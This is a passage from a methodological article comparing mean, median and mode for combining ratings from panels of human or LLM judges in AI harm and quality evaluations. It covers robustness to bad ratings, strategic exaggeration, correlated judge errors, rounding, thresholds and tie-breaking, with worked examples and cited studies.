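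| C | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1, 1, 4, 5, 5 | tied | 1 | 1 |
| E | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | tied | 1 | 1 |
| F | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The mean is the hardest rule to overturn for A, B and C, but by far the easiest for F, which all five raters considered harmful. If one rater mistakenly gives F a 1 instead of a 5, its mean falls from 4.4 to 3.6 and it drops out of the harmful group.

A threshold of 4 is near the top of the scale, so a harmful item's mean can be at most one point above it. In a panel of five, one bad rating can lower the mean by as much as 0.8. If one rating is a mistaken 1, the mean reaches 4 only if the other four add up to at least 19, which takes at least three 5s and a 4. If one rating is a mistaken 5, the item counts as harmful only if the other four average at least 3.75.

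With a high threshold, averaging protects fairly well against false alarms but poorly against missed harms, which are the worse error in most safety evaluations. This matters most when wrong ratings tend to be too low, as happens when software records an unreadable answer as the lowest score.

### When the mode is robust

The mode is robust to outliers when the most common rating leads the runner-up by more than twice the number of bad ratings, however extreme those bad ratings are. It can then be steadier than the median. For example, if nine raters give 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rating 1 leads by four votes. Replacing it as the mode takes three changed ratings, but changing a single 1 to a 5 moves the median from 1 to 2.

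Small panels rarely produce leads that large unless the raters nearly agree. The modes of items B, C and F each lead by one vote. Finer scales make this worse because they spread the same votes over more options.

Bad ratings also distort the mode more when they coincide. Random mistakes scatter across the scale and seldom change the mode, but failures with a common cause often produce the same number. Suppose the two 1s in item B came from answers that the evaluator's software could not read and recorded as the lowest score. The other three judges gave 3, 4 and 5, which have a median and mean of 4. Including the two false 1s lowers the mean to 2.8 and the median to 3, and makes the mode 1, a rating that no judge gave. Leaving out the two failures corrects this better than choosing any of the three rules.

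### Raters who exaggerate

Some bad ratings are deliberate. Suppose the raters of item B know that the evaluator will average their ratings, and each wants the mean to be as close as possible to their own opinion. If nobody else changes their rating, the rater who thinks the item is a 4 can raise the mean from 2.8 to 3.0 by reporting a 5, and the rater who thinks it is a 3 can get a mean of exactly 3.0 by reporting a 4. Raters gain by rating higher than they believe if they expect the mean to fall below their opinion, or lower if they expect it to fall above. If everyone reasons this way, the ratings drift towards the ends of the scale, and the evaluator can learn little more from the mean than how many raters aimed high and how many aimed low.

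Under the median, raters gain nothing by exaggerating. Item B's median is 3, so a rater who thinks it is a 4 can report a 5 without changing the middle rating. This rater can only move the median by reporting something below 3, which pushes it further from their own view. Likewise, the two raters who gave a 1 can only move it by reporting something above 3, which raises it further from theirs. Acting together doesn't help either, because raters who want a higher median would need help from someone who already thinks it is high enough.

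The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that if raters prefer results closer to their own opinion, the only rules that treat all raters alike and never reward a false report are medians of the ratings together with some fixed extra ratings, chosen in advance. For example, adding two fixed 5s to a panel's five ratings makes the median the panel's fourth-lowest rating. A cautious evaluator can therefore use a high quantile without giving raters a reason to exaggerate.

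With the mode, raters can benefit from a different kind of misreporting, similar to tactical voting in elections. No one else rates item B a 4, but the rater who does can switch to 5 and create a tie between 1 and 5, with two ratings each.

Moulin's result assumes that raters have honest opinions and want the score to match them. It gives no protection against someone who wants the highest or lowest score regardless, such as an employee who would like the company's model to pass, but the median still puts the usual limit on that person's influence. Even without a motive, a judge model that habitually uses the ends of the scale has more influence on a mean than one that assesses items the same way but gives more moderate ratings.

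### Two bad jurors out of five

In the medical study by Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, an answer counts as critical if the median score of the five judges reaches 0.4 out of 1 on any of seven kinds of harm. Each judge rated each kind in a separate call, so each of the 2,849 answers required 35 scores. The rule flagged 9.0% of answers in a second set of exam questions and 2.9% in a set based on research abstracts, both smaller shares than in MedQA. The study had no physicians' labels to compare these verdicts with, so it cannot show that the median made them more accurate.

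Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa offer a proof of robustness. They correctly note that the median of five scores doesn't change if the highest score rises or the lowest falls. From this they conclude that if at most two jurors are unreliable, the result equals the median of the other three.

Two unreliable jurors on a panel of five can change the median substantially. Suppose the three reliable jurors give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which have a median of 0.2. If the two unreliable jurors both give 0.9, the sorted scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and the median rises to 0.5. The answer is now rated critical, although two of the three reliable jurors saw little harm in it. Two unreliable jurors can also hide harm. Reliable scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 have a median of 0.5, but adding two zeros lowers the panel's median to 0.3.

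The claim holds if the bad scores fall on opposite sides of the reliable jurors' median, because they cancel out. If both fall above all the reliable scores, the panel's median is the highest reliable score, and if both fall below, it is the lowest. Two bad jurors therefore can't produce a critical verdict unless at least one reliable juror gave 0.4 or more. This guarantee is useful but much weaker than the paper's.

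The models on this jury could realistically make errors in the same direction. Gemma3-27B and Nemotron-30B both score above the panel's average on informational harm, the category for false or outdated medical claims, which accounted for 91 of the 121 critical verdicts on MedQA. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B partly offsets this by scoring at 0.40 times the average. On psychological harm, Gemma and Qwen both score about 50% above average.

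The median also doesn't remove the influence of a biased juror whose scores often fall in the middle, because it mainly limits the effect of the panel's highest and lowest scores. Ministral-14B, the model that wrote the answers, was the most lenient juror overall, and its score matched the panel's median in 70.6% of cases, more than any other juror's. Ties count as matches, and many of the scores were low, so this doesn't prove that Ministral determined the median that often.

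The paper's argument against the mean is also weaker than it looks. In its example, Gemma gives 0.6 and the other four jurors give about 0.1. The mean is then 0.2 (the paper says 0.18). This exaggerates the harm, since it is double the median, but it is still well below the threshold, so the verdict is the same. Even a score of 1.0 from Gemma would raise the mean only to 0.28.

### An experiment with corrupted judges

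*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) tested aggregation rules by deliberately corrupting judges' scores. It built on PoLL, an earlier method that averages the scores of several smaller judge models, keeping the panel but replacing the mean with the geometric median.

The geometric median extends the ordinary median to judges who each give several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for correctness. It treats each judge's scores as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the points. A computer can find it by starting from the mean, weighting each judge by one divided by their distance from the current location, taking the weighted average, and repeating until the location settles. Distant judges get little weight. If each judge gives only one score, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

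The 13 judges were open-weight models with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters. They rated the quality of AI responses, not their harm, on three datasets. HelpSteer 2 supplied 1,000 responses with reference scores from people, and UltraFeedback supplied 1,000 with reference scores from GPT-4. HelpSteer 3 supplied 100 comparisons with human preferences as the reference. Acharya and colleagues formed four panels of three from the judges, then replaced between 0% and 50% of the individual judges' scores with bad ones.

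They also measured how often judges fail without any interference. When software could not read a judge's answer, it recorded zeros. Averaged over the 13 judges, this happened in 0.59% of cases on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, and it never happened on UltraFeedback. One judge failed on 33% of the HelpSteer 3 comparisons. The paper identifies it as Gemma-4B, the smallest model, but its chart shows no rate above 16% for any of the 13. The 33% rate more likely belongs to one of three Claude models that judged only that dataset.

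The results depended heavily on the type of corruption. The errors in the table are root-mean-square differences from the reference scores, so lower is better.

| Replacement for the judge's scores | Error with the geometric median and with the mean |
|---|---|
| All zeros, as after a reading failure | Within 0.3 of each other |
| The mirror image of the correct scores | Within 0.3 of each other |
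| Each score set at random to the lowest or highest value | 1.18 against 1.45 (HelpSteer 2, 30% corrupted) |
| Values far off the scale, with extreme random variation | 9.2 against 4,951 (HelpSteer 2, 40% corrupted) |

We can learn little about rating scales from the last row, because HelpSteer 2 runs from 0 to 4 and no set of scores on that scale could produce an error as large as 9.2. The geometric median does this badly because, at a corruption rate of 40%, about 35% of three-judge panels contain at least two bad judges, which Acharya and colleagues acknowledge is enough to break it.

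The random extremes are a fairer test, and there the geometric median's error was 19% lower than the mean's with the same three judges. The geometric median also did better than taking the median of each attribute separately, though the two methods matched on the other types of corruption. Acharya and colleagues put more emphasis on a comparison in which this panel, with 38 billion parameters in total, beat a single 675-billion-parameter judge whose error was 1.55. But the single judge was also giving random extremes 30% of the time, with no other judges to offset them, so the ordinary mean of the small panel beat it too.

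The paper measures the natural frequency of only one type of corruption, zeros, and the gain for them was small. With no added corruption, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and up to 6.4% higher.

In a control experiment, Acharya and colleagues replaced judges' scores with the correct scores plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The mean did slightly better than the other rules, as theory predicts, because averaging is the most efficient way to cancel errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero. All the rules became more accurate as the share of noisy scores rose, which suggests that the real judges' scores were further from the truth than the noisy ones. The control shows that the geometric median's advantage comes from biased errors, but not how common such errors are. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step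 is a large test on naturally occurring failures.

The paper's main theoretical argument against averaging is that it has "unbounded bias" as soon as any judge is sometimes corrupt, however large the panel. If judge i is corrupt a share αᵢ of the time and then gives scores that average μᵢ, while the correct score is y, the bias of the mean over n judges is

(1/n) Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y)

The bias can grow without limit only if μᵢ can. With three judges, one of whom is corrupt 10% of the time, corrupt scores must average 30 points from the truth to produce a bias of one point. On a scale from 1 to K, no score can be more than K − 1 from the truth, so the bias is at most the average share of corrupt scores times K − 1. At the 3.38% failure rate and on a five-point scale, that is 0.14 points. The shift in an individual item's score can be much larger, up to 1.33 points if one of three judges fails.

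Scores can fall outside the scale, as in the HelpSteer 2 data, where the lowest score was −1 on a scale that starts at 0. An evaluator can reject such scores with a range check, and can treat unreadable answers as missing instead of as zeros. When an answer was unreadable, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa asked the juror again, up to twice, with simpler questions. These retries supplied 2.2% of their scores and left no answer unread, but if all three attempts had failed, their software would have recorded a score of no harm.

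After such checks, the remaining bad ratings lie within the scale, and the case for the median over the mean depends on the bounds for panels like item F. The geometric median adds something only when judges rate several attributes and the evaluator wants to combine them jointly. It uses straight-line distances between scores, so, like the mean, it changes if someone renumbers the categories.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

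The bounds so far depend only on the number of bad ratings, whatever their cause. If judges err independently, a bad majority is rare. For example, with five judges who are each wrong on 10% of items, three or more are wrong together on only 0.9% of items. If all five are wrong on the same items, the majority is wrong on 10% of items, and the median fails as often as a single judge.

Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of averaging. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation γ, the variance of the mean of n judges is σ²(1 + (n − 1)γ)/n. That equals the variance for a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is

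n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)γ)

As n grows, this effective panel size approaches but never exceeds 1/γ. Acharya and colleagues found average correlations between judges of 0.49 on both HelpSteer datasets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. At 0.49, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, thirteen are worth 1.9, and no number is worth more than about two. In their experiments, accuracy improved clearly up to three judges and hardly at all with a fourth.

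These figures probably overstate the problem, because the formula requires the correlation between judges' errors, and Acharya and colleagues used the correlation between judges' scores. Two excellent judges with unrelated errors would still give similar scores, since some responses really are better than others. The paper also reports how strongly one judge being near the reference score correlates with another being near it, which is closer to what the formula requires. That correlation was between 0.45 and 0.53, which again makes three judges worth about 1.5. So the conclusion seems sound for these models, even if the first calculation doesn't establish it.

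The jurors in the medical study had an average correlation of 0.43, also between scores. Taken at face value, that makes five jurors equivalent to just under two independent ones. The models come from different companies and differ in size and specialization, so choosing varied models doesn't guarantee independent errors. Repeated runs of one judge are likely to be even less independent.

One of the study's examples shows how all three rules can fail in this way. The question described a 14-year-old girl with fever, a faint rash and an enlarged liver and spleen after a summer in Indonesia, and the model answered that the typhoid bacterium was the likely cause. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa call this the textbook presentation of typhoid and say that the critical verdict may be a false positive. Yet the jurors scored the answer 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 for informational harm. One of the jurors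 who gave 0.6 had left the template's placeholder text in place of its reasons, which a range check would not catch. The lowest score came from Ministral, which was judging its own answer. The median and the mode are both 0.6 and the mean is 0.54, so all three rules put the answer well above the threshold.

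## Choosing between scores on the rating scale and scores between its points

Even when every rating is sound, the mode, median and mean produce different kinds of score. The mode is always one of the categories the rubric defines, and so is the median of an odd-sized panel. The mean usually falls between two categories. Five raters using a five-point scale can produce 21 different means, from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.2, and only five of these are categories.

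### What a category offers and what a decimal keeps

The rubric describes what each on-scale score means, so if item C scores 4, anyone can check the output against the description of a 4. Nobody can check a score of 3.2 this way, because the rubric doesn't describe it. On-scale scores are also convenient for training a content filter, since such filters usually learn to sort outputs into fixed categories.

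The median loses detail. It gives items C, D, E and F the same score of 4, although all five raters put F at 4 or above and two of them gave C a 2. The means are 3.2, 3.2, 4.0 and 4.4, which at least separate E and F from C and D. Differences of this size matter to an evaluator who has time to review only the worst outputs, or who wants to know whether a new version of a model is slightly safer than the last.

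A fractional mean, such as 3.2, also shows that the raters disagreed, because unanimous raters always produce a whole number. But raters who disagree can also produce one, as with item E, which has a mean of exactly 4.0 although only one rater gave it a 4. The mean doesn't show how far apart the raters were either, since items C and D have the same mean but very different sets of ratings.

Scores between the scale's points also let an evaluator move the threshold in small steps after the rating is finished. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use unfinished prompts, had its judge model give a harm score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no label, because the boundary of harm may vary from one sample to the next. Raising the threshold reduced the number of responses that counted as jailbreaks, but the gap between complete and incomplete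 prompts stayed at around 10%. The paper adds that any bias in the judge would affect both kinds of prompt equally. That is plausible, but a judge might be stricter with responses to one kind than to the other.

### Rounding and thresholds

Rounding a mean puts it back on the scale, but sometimes on a category that no rater chose. The means of items C and D both round to 3, though no rater gave either item a 3. A 3 might pass as a compromise for C, whose ratings are all 2s and 4s, but it doesn't reflect any rater's opinion of D, whose ratings are 1, 1, 4, 5 and 5. The median of an odd-sized panel is always a rating that at least one rater gave.

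Rounding also lowers the threshold. An evaluator who rounds the mean and then applies a threshold of 4 is using a threshold of 3.5. This doesn't change the classification of any of the six items, but it would if a mistaken 1 lowered F's mean to 3.6. F would then stay in the harmful group only if the evaluator rounded first.

Rounding needs extra care when a mean ends in exactly one half, which is common in panels of two or four. Python's built-in `round` function rounds such means to the nearest even number, so 3.5 becomes 4 but 2.5 becomes 2. It is also better to round only at the end, because rounding each of the six items' means first lowers their average from 3.23 to 3.17.

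Items C and D show a bigger problem with applying a threshold to means. Three of each item's five raters gave it a 4 or a 5, so its median of 4 reaches the threshold, but its mean of 3.2 falls well short.

A mean reaches 4 only if the ratings above 4 make up for those below it. In item C, each 2 is two points below the threshold, and the three 4s can't offset this because they are exactly at the threshold. The total is therefore four points short of what a mean of 4 requires. In item D, each 5 is one point above the threshold, but each 1 is three points below it, so the total is again four points short. A rater who gives a 4 has judged the output harmful, but that rating can't offset even one 3 when the ratings are averaged.

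A threshold of "4 or above" that makes sense for a single rating becomes much stricter when applied to a mean. An evaluator who prefers means should choose a threshold for means, for example by comparing several candidate thresholds against human labels.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that see what their user sees, chose a threshold this way for the harm scores of a single judge model. It used the scores to decide whether a response showed an understanding of the danger, and compared those decisions with the majority vote of three annotators on 225 pairs of queries and responses. Because 66.2% of the pairs fell into one class, the paper used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes. A threshold of 3 did best, at 89.4%, but the difference between it and a threshold of 4 was not statistically significant. An evaluator choosing between thresholds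 of 3.4 and 3.6 for a mean score would probably need many more labeled pairs.

### What whole-number scores cost a single judge

Wang, Zhang and Choi provide the best measurements of how much accuracy is lost by restricting scores to points on the rating scale. They found the mean more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. They tested four judge models available in 2024: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. In the simplest setting, the judge scored the quality of one response at a time from 1 to 9. They then took the mode, median or mean of the judge's probability distribution over the nine scores.

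The judges had to find the better of two responses. RewardBench supplied 2,985 pairs in which one response was known to be better, and MT-Bench supplied 1,132 pairs on which people had agreed unanimously. A method earned one point for giving the better response the higher score, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong order. The 120 cases combine the four judges, three ways of asking for a judgment and five sets of pairs, each with and without a written explanation before the judgment.

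The table shows the RewardBench results for two judges that scored each response separately and gave no explanation.

| Score taken from the judge's probabilities | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: ties | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 17% | 72.2% | 35% |
| Median | 84.6% | 17% | 73.6% | 29% |
| Mean, rounded | 85.2% | 16% | 75.0% | 26% |
| Mean | 88.0% | not reported | 79.3% | not reported |

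The rounded-mean row is the most informative because its scores differ from the mean only in being rounded to points on the scale. Rounding made GPT-4o's result 2.8 percentage points worse and Llama's 4.3 points worse, which is well over half of the mean's advantage over the mode. Most of that advantage therefore comes from allowing decimals rather than from averaging.

Ties explain nearly all of the gap. When the mode gave both responses the same score, the pair counted as half correct, so the mode's accuracy on tied pairs was 50%. The mean picked the better response in 72% of those pairs with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama. Ties made up 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's, so these gains of 22 and 19 percentage points add about 3.7 points to GPT-4o's overall accuracy and 6.7 to Llama's. The full gaps are 4.0 and 7.1 points. On pairs where the mode did not tie, the two methods were almost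 equally accurate.

A finer scale helped the rounded mean, as expected if ties were the problem. On a scale from 1 to 99, the rounded mean tied on only 3% of pairs with GPT-4o and 7% with Llama, and its accuracy came within a percentage point of the unrounded mean's. The mode did not improve, and one likely reason is that judges tend to give round numbers. In one test on this scale, GPT-4o gave multiples of five an average probability of 3.6% each, and the numbers next to them only 0.2%.

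A finer scale has drawbacks, though. The accuracy of GPT-4o's unrounded mean fell slightly on it, from 88.0% to 86.7%. A whole number from 1 to 99 also has few of the advantages of a category, because nobody will write 99 descriptions of harm that a reviewer could tell apart.

Some on-scale scores produce fewer ties than others. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried the 1st percentile, which gives a response a low score if the judge assigned even a 1% probability to a low score. With Llama on MT-Bench, the 1st percentile was 79.2% accurate, compared with 73.9% for the median and 81.5% for the mean, and it tied on 23% of pairs, compared with 40% for the median. With GPT-4o, it was more accurate than the median by less than a percentage point. For harm ratings, the equivalent is a very high percentile, which an evaluator would also choose if understating harm were far worse than overstating it.

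### Picking the better response and labelling one

The results were less consistent on RewardBench's safety section, which has 740 pairs. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 16 of the 24 safety cases, equally accurate in two and less accurate in six. In the other sections and MT-Bench, the mean was more accurate in 76 of 96 cases.

The benefit of using the mean depended largely on whether the judge wrote an explanation before scoring. When judges scored each response separately without an explanation, the mean did better on the safety pairs for all four models, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. When they wrote an explanation first, the mean did a point better with GPT-4o, made no real difference with Mistral and Prometheus, and did 3.2 points worse with Llama.

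Written explanations tend to concentrate a judge's probability on one score, so the mean adds less information. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities was about 10% of the length of the scale without an explanation and 4% with one. Across all sections, explanations reduced the mean's lead over the mode from 4.0 points to 2.3 with GPT-4o and from 7.1 to 3.1 with Llama. An evaluator whose judge reasons at length before scoring should therefore expect a smaller benefit from the mean than the headline figures suggest. Newer models may behave differently.

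Comparing two responses is also a different task from labelling one. Suppose a judge's mean harm scores for two responses are 4.3 and 4.1, and both round to 4. In a test of which response is worse, the judge loses half a point for the tie. An evaluator who only needs to know whether each response is harmful loses nothing, because both labels are right. A harm label is wrong when the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, and accuracy on pairs doesn't measure that. Even the safety pairs don't test harm ratings directly, since the judges were told to assess overall quality, with "ethicality" listed as one factor among several.

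A mean between two points on the scale can reflect either one model's uncertainty or disagreement among raters. A judge model that gives a 60% probability to 3 and 40% to 4 has a mean of 3.4. So does a panel with ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, where two of the five raters considered the harm more serious. Wang, Zhang and Choi found only a weak correlation between the spread of a judge's probabilities and the spread of people's opinions. On MT-Bench, it was between 0.14 and 0.24 when judges scored responses separately. On HelpSteer2, it reached 0.36 for correctness but was about zero for complexity and verbosity.

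A mean was also no better than a mode at representing the range of people's opinions. The researchers measured how far GPT-4o's helpfulness scores would have to shift to match the full set of human ratings of each response. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.218 for the mode, 0.221 for the mean and 0.188 for GPT-4o's full set of probabilities. An evaluator who cares about disagreement should keep the whole distribution, because a single score doesn't preserve that disagreement, even if it is a decimal.

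Decimal scores also help less with panels than with a single judge's probabilities. A mean computed from those probabilities can take almost any value, so exact ties are rare. The mean of a five-rater panel moves in steps of 0.2, and two of the six example items tie at 3.2.

### What an expected score keeps and loses

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, give a mathematical argument for the mean of a judge's probabilities, which statisticians call the expected score. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 1 − ε to a score s and ε to another score t, where ε is less than one half. The mode is s whatever the value of ε. The expected score is

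s + ε(t − s)

which changes whenever ε does. In one of the paper's examples, a judge is 62% sure of a 3 and gives nearly all the rest to a 4, so the expected score is 3.38. A judge that was 95% sure of the 3 would have an expected score of 3.05. The mode is 3 in both cases, and the difference in confidence disappears.

The theorem proves that the mode can lose information that the mean keeps, but the mean can lose information too. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a scale from 1 to 3, in which one judge is evenly split between 1 and 3 and another is certain of a 2. Both have an expected score of 2. The mode separates them, because the first judge has a tie between 1 and 3 and the second has a clear 2. Any single number must treat some different sets of opinions as the same, so the fact that the mode loses information can't settle which number an evaluator should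 use.

*TrustJudge* measured how often a judge's scores contradict its own direct comparisons. A contradiction occurs when the response with the higher score does not win the comparison, or when two responses have equal scores and the judge still prefers one. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, whole-number scores on a five-point scale led to contradictions in 23.32% of pairs. Expected scores alone reduced this to 17.08%, a 100-point scale alone to 17.94%, and the two together to 14.89%.

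Part of this improvement comes from how a contradiction is defined. Equal scores count as a contradiction unless the direct comparison is also a tie, so any method that produces fewer equal scores has an advantage. The improvement in accuracy was much smaller. On the five-point scale, the new scores were closer to human-checked scores than the ordinary ones were in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge, which is close to chance. In a separate breakdown by subject, ordinary scores contradicted direct comparisons slightly less often than the new scores did in mathematics (19.41% against 19.55%).

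Finer scores were more useful for choosing training data. Wang, Song and colleagues used a judge's scores to pick better and worse responses, then trained models to prefer the better ones. Switching from whole numbers on a five-point scale to expected scores on a 100-point scale raised the win rate on a standard test from 20.9% to 24.2% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 15.1% to 18.8% for a Qwen model with 7 billion. This kind of training depends on knowing which response is better, so ties waste data, but a filter that learns to recognise categories of harm doesn't depend on such comparisons.

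Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of score using six judge models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models rated summaries, conversations, explanations and translations on five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100. Expected scores matched the order of human ratings better than the most probable score did in most of the usable runs. Each of the five scales was best for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

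They also trained a small model to combine the six judges' scores and varied its inputs. With only the most probable scores, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.263, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. With only expected scores, it was 0.310, and with both it was 0.367. The most probable score therefore carries information that the expected score doesn't, as the example of the split judge suggests. Adding measures such as the judge's confidence raised the correlation to 0.378, a gain that could be due to chance.

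None of these tasks involved harm, and rank correlation favors fine distinctions, much as choosing between two responses does. The datasets also had only one human score per output, so the study could not test whether expected scores reflect disagreement between people. Still, the results suggest that an evaluator with access to a judge's probabilities should store both kinds of score instead of choosing one too early.

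### When a score between verdicts has no meaning

*DLawBench* supports the opposite choice, a score on the rating scale. One of its requirements is that a model acting as a client's lawyer ask who found a disputed will. If the three judges' scores are 1, 1 and 0, the mean of 0.67 would give the model two thirds of the credit, even though it either asked the question or didn't.

Using the mean would have changed scores on some of the benchmark's measures much more than on others. In the benchmark's comparison of the two rules on 168,383 sets of scores, the two most affected measures call for professional judgment about each case. Scores for whether the model asked the questions that experts had listed would have changed by an average of 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores for whether its written advice covered the right legal issues would have changed by an average of 0.066. About half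 of the scores on each of these measures would have changed by more than 0.05. On the other measures, the average change was 0.035 to 0.040, and between 26% and 31% of scores would have changed by more than 0.05. The largest change was 0.333, which occurs when a panel gives scores of 1, 1 and 0.

These figures show that the rules disagree but not which one is right. Ten legal experts checked the judges' verdicts on 422 requirements, and the panel agreed with the majority of experts on 95.5% of them. Pairs of experts agreed less often, on 89.4%. But the panel's high agreement can't be evidence against the mean, because rounding the mean of three yes-or-no verdicts always gives the majority's answer. The two rules differ only if the evaluator keeps the 0.67 as partial credit instead of rounding it.

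The argument is also weaker for most of the scores that *DLawBench* combines. These are shares of requirements met in a whole consultation, so a score of 0.67 is meaningful. The median of three judges' shares can also differ from the result of a majority vote on each requirement. Suppose there are three requirements, and each judge decides that the model met a different two. Every judge's share is 0.67, and so are the median and the mean. But two of the three judges decided that each requirement was met, so a majority vote on each one gives a score of 1. To follow the majority's verdicts, an evaluator has to combine the judges' answers on each requirement before calculating the share.

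For harm ratings, how strong the argument is depends on the rubric. If the question is whether an output contains working instructions for a weapon, a score of 0.67 describes how the panel voted, not what the output contains. On a severity scale, a score between 3 and 4 can make sense if the two categories differ only in the amount of harm. It makes less sense if the higher category requires something specific, such as irreversible damage, which an output either could or couldn't cause.

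*DLawBench* keeps every judge's score alongside the median. Storing individual ratings costs almost nothing, and it lets an evaluator publish a category for each item, rank items by their means, and change either choice later without paying for new ratings.

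## Settling ties and items without a majority

The mode leaves items D and E tied, and strict majority leaves B, D and E without a score. These cases need a rule, which is often a software default that nobody on the evaluation team chose. The rule matters because many tie-breaking rules shift every tied item in the same direction, so their effects on the harmful rate add up instead of cancelling out.

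### How often panels tie

If three raters each pick one of five categories independently and with equal chances, the panel has a 48% chance of having no single mode. This happens only when all three ratings differ. The second rating has a 4/5 chance of differing from the first, and if it does, the third has a 3/5 chance of differing from both. Multiplying these gives 12/25, or 48%.

Five raters can produce 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely sequences of ratings. The mode ties in the 120 sequences where all five ratings differ. It also ties in the 900 sequences where two categories get two ratings each and a third gets one (10 pairs of categories × 3 choices for the third × 30 orders). In total, the mode ties in 1,020 sequences, or 32.6%.

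There is also no strict majority when one category gets two ratings and three others get one each, as in item B. This pattern adds 5 × 4 × 60 = 1,200 sequences, so 2,220 of the 3,125 sequences (71.0%) have no strict majority.

Real ratings usually cluster. If the five categories have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, two given raters match with probability Σp² = 0.26, and three match with probability Σp³ = 0.082. The chance that three ratings all differ is then

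1 − 3 × 0.26 + 2 × 0.082 = 0.384

The last term corrects the middle term, which counts a panel of three matching ratings three times. The table extends both calculations to other panel sizes.

| Raters | No single mode: equal chances | No single mode: clustered | No strict majority: equal chances | No strict majority: clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.0% | 38.4% | 48.0% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 28.8% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 75.9% |
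| 5 | 32.6% | 28.6% | 71.0% | 55.0% |

Even when ratings cluster around the middle category, with that category four times as likely as either end, more than a third of three-rater panels have no mode.

Raters who look at the same output agree more than this model assumes, and ties are rare when many raters choose among few labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judge models sorted items into three classes. They tied on 11 of 1,000 items in one dataset and 4 of 1,000 in another, whereas random choices would tie on 18.1%. Even with 100 human annotators per item, three datasets had exact ties for the top label on 28 of 3,000 items. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, reports ties on well under 1% of items with 21 judges and three labels. Harm panels, by contrast, tend to have few raters and five or more levels.

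A reported tie rate can also be low because of the tie-breaking rule. *Safety Direction Adapter* uses three judge models. When valid votes tie, it takes the label from the largest of the tied models, and when only one judge gives a valid vote, it counts that vote as the majority. A case stays unresolved only if no judge gives a valid label. The paper reports that fewer than 0.01% of cases were unresolved, but this figure measures how often all three judges gave unreadable answers, not how often they disagreed.

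### Even panels under the median

An odd number of raters gives every panel a single middle rating, unless a rating is missing. If one of the 5s in item E is unreadable, the remaining ratings are 3, 3, 4 and 5. The lower median is 3, the upper median is 4 and their average is 3.5, so the item is classed as harmful only under the upper median.

When exactly half of the raters score an item at or above the threshold, the lower median is below the threshold and the upper median is at or above it. With four raters, a threshold of 4 and all five ratings equally likely, this happens in 6 × 0.4² × 0.6² = 34.6% of panels.

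When one middle rating is 3 or less and the other is 4 or 5, averaging them nearly always gives the same result as taking the lower median. The average reaches 4 only if the two ratings are 3 and 5, which happens in 4.8% of all panels. An ordinary median function averages the middle ratings, so an evaluator who applies one to four ratings has mostly chosen the lenient convention, perhaps without noticing.

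Python's *statistics* module offers all three versions, as `median`, `median_low` and `median_high`. The library documented in GLAIR's *Aggregation* combines repeated judge results, and it takes the upper median so that the score corresponds to a real judge's output. The lower median would do that equally well, so this isn't a reason to prefer the upper one. The library also discards failed judges before it aggregates, so a panel of five can become a panel of four.

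If understating harm is even slightly worse than overstating it, the best score for an evenly split panel is at least the upper median. This assumes that higher numbers mean more harm; on a scale where they mean a better response, the upper median favours the model under test.

### Which way each convention pushes

Under the mode, C and F are harmful and A and B are not, however ties are settled. The table shows the results for D and E under different conventions.

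| Convention | Item D (1 and 5 tie) | Item E (3 and 5 tie) | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 5 | 5 | 67% |
| Least severe | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| First listed, if ratings are in ascending order | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Random | 1 or 5 | 3 or 5 | 33%, 50% or 67% |
| Median of the tied values, averaged | 3 | 4 | 50% |
| Median of the whole panel | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| Another rater | 1, 5 or still tied | 3, 5 or still tied | 33% to 67% |
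| No score | none | none | 50% of the four scored items |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items have a tie between two values, one on each side of the threshold. Choosing the more severe value counts all 100 as harmful and choosing the less severe counts none, a difference of ten percentage points in the harmful rate. Tossing a coin for each item counts about 50 as harmful, and between 40 and 60 in 95% of runs. Anyone who needs only the rate can count each tied item as half harmful and get exactly 50. For labels on individual items, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* replaces the coin with a good substitute, a hash. This is a scrambled number that depends only on the item and its votes, so the choice is arbitrary but the same in every run.

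Breaking ties by choosing the most severe rating applies caution only to tied items. Item B is item D with one 5 changed to a 3. That change leaves 1 as the only mode, so the score falls from 5 to 1. An evaluator who wants to err on the side of caution will get steadier results from a high quantile, which applies the same caution to every item.

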